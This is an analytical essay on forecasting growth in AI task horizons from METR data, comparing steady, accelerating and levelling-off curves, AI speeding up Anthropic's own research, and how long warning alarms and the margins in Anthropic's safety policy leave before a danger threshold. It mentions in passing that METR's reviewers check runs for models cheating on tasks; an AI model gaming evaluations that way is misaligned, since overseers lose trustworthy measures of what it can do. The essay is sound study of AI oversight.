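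Logan Zoellner compared the horizon to the time a grandmaster must think per move to beat the best chess program. That time would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then jumped to infinity. A direct measure of playing strength would show no jump. If the same is true of task horizons, an infinite horizon means that human time has stopped being a useful unit, and AI's abilities may be growing no faster than before.

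Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's paper, basically agreed with Kokotajlo. The paper left out a superexponential forecast because nobody could choose the rate of shortening without relying heavily on prior beliefs, and Kwa asked whether it should be 10% or 20%. In the example, using 20% instead of 10% halves the longest possible wait, from 40 months to 20.

Even if Kokotajlo is right, his argument does not establish when the doubling times start to shorten. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reaches several years and speed up only after that. AI would then reach a danger horizon of 2,000 hours on the same date as under steady growth, and the date would be earlier only for danger horizons longer than several years.

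### If each doubling takes more time

If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, successive tenfold increases in AI's horizon take 3.7, 5.1 and 7.0 times as long as the first doubling. The trend still passes every finite horizon eventually, but errors about distant horizons shift the predicted date more. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If the danger horizon is 20,000 hours instead of 2,000, AI reaches it 28 months later, about twice the delay under steady growth. If it is 200 hours, AI reaches it 20 months earlier.

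We have two main reasons to expect slower growth. The first is that AI companies may have used up a temporary source of gains. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase this kind of training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The post's best guess in early 2026 was that growth would slow that year and return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

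A reader of the post thought that 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier slope after o3, but the post's author wanted to see more models before calling this a trend. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives no sign that growth in 50% horizons has slowed.

Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America noted that it is harder to use when success is difficult to define or slow to become clear, as in deciding what to research next. Many 2,000-hour projects are like this, so training might become less effective as tasks get longer, even if computing power keeps growing.

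The other reason is money. Companies have increased the computing power used for AI severalfold each year, and continuing after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. According to *METR Time Horizons*, Whitfill and co-authors found in 2025 that computing power had grown three- to fourfold a year and task horizons at about the same rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites their work as attributing 46% of the growth in horizons to algorithms and the rest to computing power.

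These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay a slowdown would cause. Suppose that horizons now double every four months and that computing power begins to grow half as fast, measured in doublings per year. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, horizons grow at 73% of their current rate, and their doubling time rises to 5.5 months. The wait for a 2,000-hour horizon then grows from 26.6 months to 36.4.

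But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed by half as well, the doubling time would be eight months and the wait 53 months. A tenfold error in the danger horizon would shift the predicted date by 18 months in the first case and 27 in the second. A single lasting slowdown is enough to increase the effect of the error, even if the doubling time then stays constant.

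### If growth levels off

Growth could also approach a ceiling. The usual model is a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a maximum, C. On this curve, the ratio of the horizon to the remaining gap, H/(C − H), doubles at a steady pace. The wait is therefore

T = D × [log₂(H/h) + log₂((C − h)/(C − H))]

where D is now the doubling time far below the ceiling. The first logarithm is the usual distance in doublings, and the second is the delay caused by the ceiling.

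At a four-month doubling time, a ceiling of 20,000 hours delays the crossing of 2,000 hours by less than three weeks, and a ceiling of 4,000 hours delays it by four months. A ceiling of 2,200 hours, only 10% above the danger horizon, lengthens the wait from 26.6 months without a ceiling to 40.4, and a ceiling of 2,020 hours doubles it to 53.2. If the ceiling is 2,000 hours or below, AI never crosses. When the danger horizon is near the ceiling, an error of a few percent can shift the date more than a tenfold error did under steady growth, and no formula based on ratios gives a stable date.

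METR does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In the example, a ceiling of 2,200 hours would reduce today's growth rate by less than 1%, too little for METR to detect. METR's decision is sensible, but it does not settle whether the horizon has a ceiling.

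In one of three scenarios Anthropic published, exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, or shortages of energy and chips slow progress. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered this scenario unlikely because no flattening was visible. The lack of visible flattening is weak evidence against the scenario, because flattening would not be visible until the horizon was a substantial fraction of the ceiling. It does count against a ceiling close to current horizons.

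### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best recent evidence about the curve is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

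According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

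METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the index covers mainly tasks with clear answers.

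Growth is superexponential only if the pace keeps rising. If progress doubled in speed once and then stayed at that speed, horizons would still grow exponentially, with a doubling time half as long. The three-doublings rule would still hold, but a tenfold error would shift the predicted date by half as many months.

The data could also contain a single jump, which would bring every crossing date forward by the same amount without changing the pace afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the model Mythos, but that data from the unreleased models METR included rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. In that version, AI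 speeds up research by less than METR's headline figure implies.

Task horizons offer only a rough check on this acceleration, because they need not speed up by the same factor as Anthropic's index. METR's trend for models released from 2023 to 2025 had a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. If horizons had sped up as much as the index, they would now double every 2.3 months. With the factor of 1.4 for all developers, they would double every 3.1 months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate 3.6 months, which is closer to the second figure, though their interval includes both. The horizon data do not yet show a doubling of the pace.

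Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's internal data. METR's Anthropic data come mostly from benchmarks, so they can't rule out that progress is speeding up only on benchmarks.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts within a week. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if AI causes about 80% of a twofold speed-up, AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive from their model, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

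Kokotajlo had also given even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. After the revision, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

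The change in their predicted date depends partly on the growth curve they assume. One method extends the recent pace of progress in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, with no further acceleration from AI, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates exponentially from Anthropic staff's estimates of how much faster AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. The full model, in which automation keeps raising the pace, gives February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. So the faster pace alone is enough to bring the milestone forward to 2027 or 2028, and continued acceleration makes it several months to about a year and a half earlier still.

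The forecasters also required AI to have sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This made the model's predictions later, because it implied that the speedup was growing more slowly than in most of the simulations.

The group has revised its forecasts before because its estimate of this feedback changed. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project introduced a model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous one. A major reason was that the new model predicted a smaller AI speedup of research before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's evidence suggested that this estimate of the speedup was too low. The revisions required a new view of how strongly AI progress feeds back into research, but not of what AI must be able to do.

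### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even the current pace may be hard to maintain. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, because their speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress.

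Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so AI must speed them up more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that the speed-up today must be about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report. Progress accelerates if the speed-up grows more than enough to offset the harder discoveries, and slows if it grows less than that, even though AI is still helping.

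Tadepalli turns this race into a model with two conditions. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, and it must produce more research from each unit of computing power, which he calls efficiency. Without enough capability, the tasks that only humans can do hold everything up. Without enough efficiency, companies spread a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks. Each condition has a rate of return, which measures how much that side of progress gains from additional research:

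- r_E, the efficiency return, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- r_C, the capability return, is the number of times the most research that humans could allow doubles, if AI labour were unlimited.

In this model, the smaller of the two, r*, determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. With computing power and human labour fixed, AI progress accelerates indefinitely if r* is above 1, settles into exponential growth at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

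Tadepalli uses METR's task horizons to estimate the capability return. From the spread of task lengths in METR's suite, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. His best estimate of the capability return is 3.45, well above 1. For the efficiency return, he divides the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 in logarithmic units, by the growth in research labour, 0.86, which gives 1.07. With a return this close to 1, growth accelerates very slowly, and in the long run doubling cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5%.

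Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random, 200,000 times, from the ranges in published evidence. In 49% of the draws, both returns exceeded 1, so progress sustained its own acceleration. In another 37%, the return on capability was high enough but the return on efficiency was not. He warns that 49% is not a probability, because the ranges only cover the published estimates and the data are noisy and mostly historical. The 95% interval for r* ran from 0.44 to 2.21. Doubling cumulative research cuts the growth rate by about a third at the low end of that interval and more than doubles it at the high end.

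Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration sustains itself, compared with almost none for the exact growth rate of task horizons. So METR's trend can be very useful for estimating the current doubling time while providing little evidence about whether it will shorten or lengthen.

The model leaves out the computing power that companies use to train AI systems and run experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration that the model allows. The model also holds total computing power fixed, while companies are still adding to theirs. Progress could therefore keep speeding up for some years even if r* is below 1. METR's finding at Anthropic is consistent with r* being above or below 1, because the company's computing power and staff were both growing.

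### How soon the curves would separate

New measurements of task horizons will not distinguish the curves for some time. If the horizon is 20 hours now and the next doubling takes four months, steady growth will bring it to about 160 hours in a year. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it will be 209 hours, and if each is 10% longer, 135. The highest of these is only about one and a half times the lowest, while METR's interval for a single model usually spans a factor of two in each direction. After two years, the horizon will be about 8,300 hours with shortening doublings, 1,280 with steady growth and 610 with lengthening doublings, which are far enough apart to distinguish. But the superexponential curve would have passed 2,000 hours almost four months before then.

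Direct measurements of how fast research is progressing, especially repeated estimates of how much AI contributes, could distinguish between the curves sooner. METR has made one such assessment, at Anthropic. A second one a few months later would help show whether the speed-up was still growing, if Anthropic let METR publish enough of the evidence.

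## Why the same arithmetic makes warning short

A tenfold error in the danger horizon moves the crossing date by only 13.3 months at a four-month doubling time, because the task horizon grows tenfold in 13.3 months. An alarm at one-tenth of the danger horizon therefore leaves only 13.3 months to act. If A is the alarm horizon, the horizon at which people have agreed to act, the warning interval is

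W = D × log₂(H/A)

If the alarm is at 1/f of the danger horizon, the warning time W equals D × log₂(f), where D is the doubling time. An error of a factor of f in the danger horizon moves the predicted date by the same number of months. With a doubling time of seven months, a tenfold error moves the date by 23.3 months, and an alarm at one-tenth of the danger horizon gives 23.3 months' warning. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, both figures fall to 12.0 months. Faster growth therefore reduces the error in the predicted date and the time to respond by the same proportion.

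| Alarm as a share of the danger horizon | Alarm horizon in the example | Doublings | Warning if D is 3.6 months | Warning if D is 4 months | Warning if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 hours | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 1/4 | 500 hours | 2.00 | 7.2 months | 8.0 months | 14.0 months |
| 1/10 | 200 hours | 3.32 | 12.0 months | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |
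| 1/100 | 20 hours | 6.64 | 23.9 months | 26.6 months | 46.5 months |

At half the 2,000-hour danger horizon, AI would still be 1,000 hours short of it, but with a four-month doubling time, the trend would close that gap in four months. By comparison, the climb from 20 hours to 1,000 takes 22.6 months.

If the horizon grew linearly and reached 2,000 hours on the same date, an alarm at 200 hours would give 24 months' warning instead of 13.3, although the date would be much harder to predict.

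Recent growth in horizons provides a rough check on the table. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, an alarm set at one-sixth of a danger horizon would have given about nine months' warning, close to the 9.3 months the formula gives for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The intervals would be shorter under superexponential growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, AI goes from 200 to 2,000 hours in 8.3 months. They would also be shorter if tasks between those lengths were all about equally hard for AI, as Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

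### When the danger horizon is uncertain

People can only set an alarm at a fraction of their best guess for the danger horizon. Suppose their best guess is 2,000 hours and they set the alarm at one-tenth of that, 200 hours. With a four-month doubling time, they get 13.3 months' warning if the guess is right and 26.6 months if the danger horizon is really 20,000 hours. If it is really 200 hours, they get no warning, because the guess was too high by the same factor of ten that they had allowed as a margin.

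To get 12 months' warning even in that case, people need an alarm that goes off 12 months before the trend reaches H/10. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in 12 months, so the alarm horizon is

A = H / (10 × 2^(12/D))

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so an alarm meant to give a year's warning must be set at 25 hours. In the example, AI reaches that level in 1.3 months. If doubling takes seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year and the alarm can be set at 61 hours, which AI reaches in 11.3 months. If doubling takes 3.6 months, the alarm must be set at 20 hours, which AI has already reached, so the alarm should go off immediately.

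These alarms protect against a guess that is up to ten times too high, but the error could be larger. Someone whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of a factor of ten thinks there is a 16% chance that the danger horizon is below 200 hours. If the danger horizon is 20 hours, no alarm can give a year's warning, because AI in the example has already reached it.

The example's starting point may also be too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. If the current horizon is 40 hours, the trend passed the 25-hour alarm 2.7 months ago at the faster pace, or will reach the 61-hour alarm in 4.3 months at the slower one.

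### The cost of an early alarm

A low alarm has a serious drawback if it triggers restrictions, such as a halt to training stronger systems, because they can start too early. Suppose restrictions begin at 25 hours, the doubling time is four months and the danger horizon is 2,000 hours. The restrictions then start 25.3 months before the trend would have reached the danger horizon. Twelve months would have been enough, so they start 13.3 months too early. If the danger horizon is 20,000 hours, they start 26.6 months too early. With a seven-month doubling time and an alarm at 61 hours, they start 23.3 months too early if the danger horizon is 2,000 hours and 46.5 months too early if it is 20,000.

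Raising the alarm horizon reduces this problem but makes the warning more likely to come too late. The next table shows the trade-off at a four-month doubling time for someone whose median estimate of the danger horizon is 2,000 hours, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten.

| Alarm horizon | Months until AI reaches it | Chance of less than 12 months' warning | Premature restriction if the danger horizon is 2,000 hours |
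|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 1.3 | 16% | 13.3 months |
| 50 hours | 5.3 | 24% | 9.3 months |
| 100 hours | 9.3 | 35% | 5.3 months |
| 200 hours | 13.3 | 46% | 1.3 months |

Raising the alarm from 25 hours to 50 shortens the restriction by four months and adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of a late warning. This is worthwhile only if a late warning would be less harmful than about 48 months of restriction. For a move from 100 hours to 200, the threshold is about 34 months. Someone who expects a late warning to mean a catastrophe will choose the lowest alarm on the list, and someone who expects it to mean a few months of hurried work will choose one of the higher ones.

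The case for waiting is stronger when growth is slower. If the horizon doubles every seven months, moving the alarm from 25 hours to 50 saves seven months of restriction but raises the chance of a late warning from 8% to 14%. The two choices break even when a late warning is as bad as over ten years of restriction.

A company can also respond to an alarm by preparing first and restricting its models only later. In the example, it could start building a safeguard when AI reaches 25 hours and restrict its models only if they reach 200 hours before the safeguard is ready. If the work takes the planned 12 months, the company never has to restrict anything. If the alarm is false, the company will have built the safeguard a year or two too soon, perhaps for systems that will have changed a lot by the time anyone needs it.

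Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of the protections tied to its threshold on automated research. It does not set any of these additional thresholds.

### Why an alarm can go off late

The formula assumes that the horizon rises smoothly and that people notice immediately when it passes the alarm. In practice, it rises in steps as companies release models. The jump from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours to Claude Opus 4.6's of about 12 was almost 1.3 doublings. A jump of that size can pass both an alarm at half the danger horizon and the danger horizon itself. If every jump were that large, the one that passed the alarm would also pass the danger horizon about one time in five. An alarm at one-tenth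 of the danger horizon is much safer, because a single release would have to raise the horizon at least tenfold to pass both.

Steps make the length of the warning unpredictable, by up to the time between two releases, but they don't shorten it on average, because they can delay the crossing as well as the alarm. The delay between when a company first uses a model internally and when it releases it does shorten the warning, if the danger comes from internal use and the alarm depends on public models. If the company uses the model for three months before releasing it, outsiders get three months less warning.

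Measuring a model's horizon also takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. METR chooses the software that lets the model use tools, tries this setup on a small set of tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but failures often force restarts, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR doesn't measure every model. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured horizon.

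If D is four months, a two-month delay removes half the warning from an alarm set at half the danger horizon. To guarantee 12 months' warning despite the delay, people would have to lower the alarm from 25 hours to 18, a level AI has already passed in the example. At the slower pace, they would have to lower it from 61 hours to 50.

Errors in the measured horizon matter more for an alarm than for a forecast many doublings ahead. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in human times could be a factor of 2.3. If the published horizons are too short by that much, an alarm set at one-tenth of the danger horizon goes off 4.8 months late at the faster pace, leaving 8.5 months of warning. An alarm set at one-half goes off after AI has crossed the danger horizon. The error does no harm if people estimated the danger horizon on the same faulty scale, but they usually base their estimates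 on ideas about real work.

The 16-hour limit on METR's measurements was a more basic problem in May 2026, because it ruled out alarms at 25, 61 or 200 hours. An alarm at 16 hours would have been low enough, since even if the danger horizon is 200 hours, it gives 14.6 months' warning at a four-month doubling time and 25.5 months' at a seven-month one. But AI has already passed 16 hours in the example, and a test suite with that limit cannot be used to measure when AI reaches the next alarm.

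METR has since added much longer tasks, as Faisal reported, but their human completion times are only estimates. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, said "We've just lost our yardstick". It advised them to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it, and argued that it hardly mattered whether the best model's true horizon was 12 hours or 16. This is right for a forecast, because the difference shifts the predicted date by only 1.7 months at a four-month doubling time. But an alarm depends on the current horizon, and 1.7 months is a large part of a four-month warning.

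The explainer also extended the seven-month trend, which put week-long tasks in 2028. If Faisal's account of the November update is right, AI reached them in 2026. A safety review scheduled for the predicted date would be more than a year late, so an alarm should depend on a measured horizon rather than a calendar date.

### Safety margins in Anthropic's policy

Developers' safety policies also include margins, usually set as lengths of time. Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, promises a Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Each report covers models up to a cutoff date at most 30 days before publication. A model that just misses the cutoff may therefore wait about seven months to be covered.

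The policy has a faster procedure for models that pose significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed. If the company uses such a model only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose these risks. The 30 days start at that determination, not when staff begin to use the model, so a slow determination pushes the deadline back.

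The policy does not measure danger in task horizons. Converting its periods to doublings shows how far the trend moves while they run.

| Period | Length | Doublings if D is 3.6 months | Doublings if D is 4 months | Doublings if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 days | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Shortest interval between Risk Reports | 3 months | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
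| Longest interval between Risk Reports | 6 months | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Longest wait for a model that misses a report | 7 months | 1.94 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

The 30-day limit is short enough at any of these rates, since the horizon grows by about a fifth at most in that time. The longest interval between reports, six months, is more of a concern because the horizon grows 1.8-fold in that time if it doubles every seven months, but 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. To keep growth between reports to 1.8-fold at the faster rate, Anthropic would have to publish one every 3.1 months, which is almost the shortest interval in its range.

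An earlier version of the policy also expressed a margin as a factor, a "6x scaling buffer". ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic admitted that it had completed evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. The delay mattered little, since the horizon grows by less than 2% in three days even at the faster pace. Leaving the buffer untested was the more serious lapse, because a factor of six is 2.6 doublings.

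That buffer concerned the scale of AI training, so its length in months depends on how fast the scale grows. The current policy gives a hypothetical example in which computing power and algorithms together provide a ninefold gain in a year. A sixfold buffer would then last 9.8 months. If progress doubled in speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold and the buffer would last 4.9 months. A company that needs a certain number of months to respond must therefore raise the factor whenever progress speeds up. A buffer set as a fixed period would allow more growth as progress sped up.

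It can be hard to tell when a warning threshold has been met. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. The earlier pace is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company had already crossed the threshold. Some doubt remains, because METR's interval for the speed-up extended down to 1.5. But METR needed a year of data to estimate the speed-up, and the horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months.

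An alarm also has to lead to action. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because if one developer paused, less careful competitors might set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that even the safety goals Anthropic sets for itself are not hard commitments. If developers have to agree on a response after the alarm, the negotiations use up part of the warning interval.

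### Whether a stable date permits waiting

If even a tenfold error in the danger horizon hardly changes the predicted date, someone could argue that there is no hurry, and that researchers could find the true danger horizon before anyone pays for safeguards.

But the date is stable only relative to the size of the error. At a four-month doubling time, learning the true danger horizon could change the wait from 26.6 months to 13.3 or 39.9. A safeguard that takes 12 months to build will be ready in time in all three cases if work begins today, but if work begins in a year, it will be too late for the 13.3-month case.

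Research on the danger horizon uses up some of this time. Suppose a study takes six months and finds that the danger horizon is 200 hours. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it rises from 20 hours to 57 during the study, leaving 7.3 months to build a safeguard that takes 12. If it doubles every seven months, 17.3 months remain, which is enough. Waiting for the study before starting the safeguard is safe only if the two together take less time than AI needs to reach the lowest plausible danger horizon. If that horizon is 200 hours and the safeguard takes 12 months, the study can take 1.3 months at the four-month doubling time and 11.3 months at the seven-month one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, there is no time for a study.

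METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating only how much AI speeds up research. Finding out at what horizon AI becomes dangerous is probably harder, so it might take longer. The horizon grows by 55% in eleven weeks if it doubles every four months.

A study of the danger horizon can still be worth doing. Suppose it takes six months and shows that the horizon is at least 667 hours, a third of the best guess. At the faster pace, the alarm that guarantees 12 months' warning moves from 25 hours to 83 hours, which AI reaches in 8.2 months instead of 1.3. Only 2.2 months of that delay remain when the study ends, and anyone who needed the guarantee had to act before then. At the slower pace, the study ends well before the original alarm, so people can use the full delay of about a year.

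A company can therefore reasonably wait for the study to finish before it starts preparing if horizons double every seven months and the lowest plausible danger horizon is 200 hours. At the recent pace, it must begin preparing while the study is still under way. It can set a deadline for the safeguard before settling how long the danger horizon is, because the predicted date changes little with the horizon chosen.
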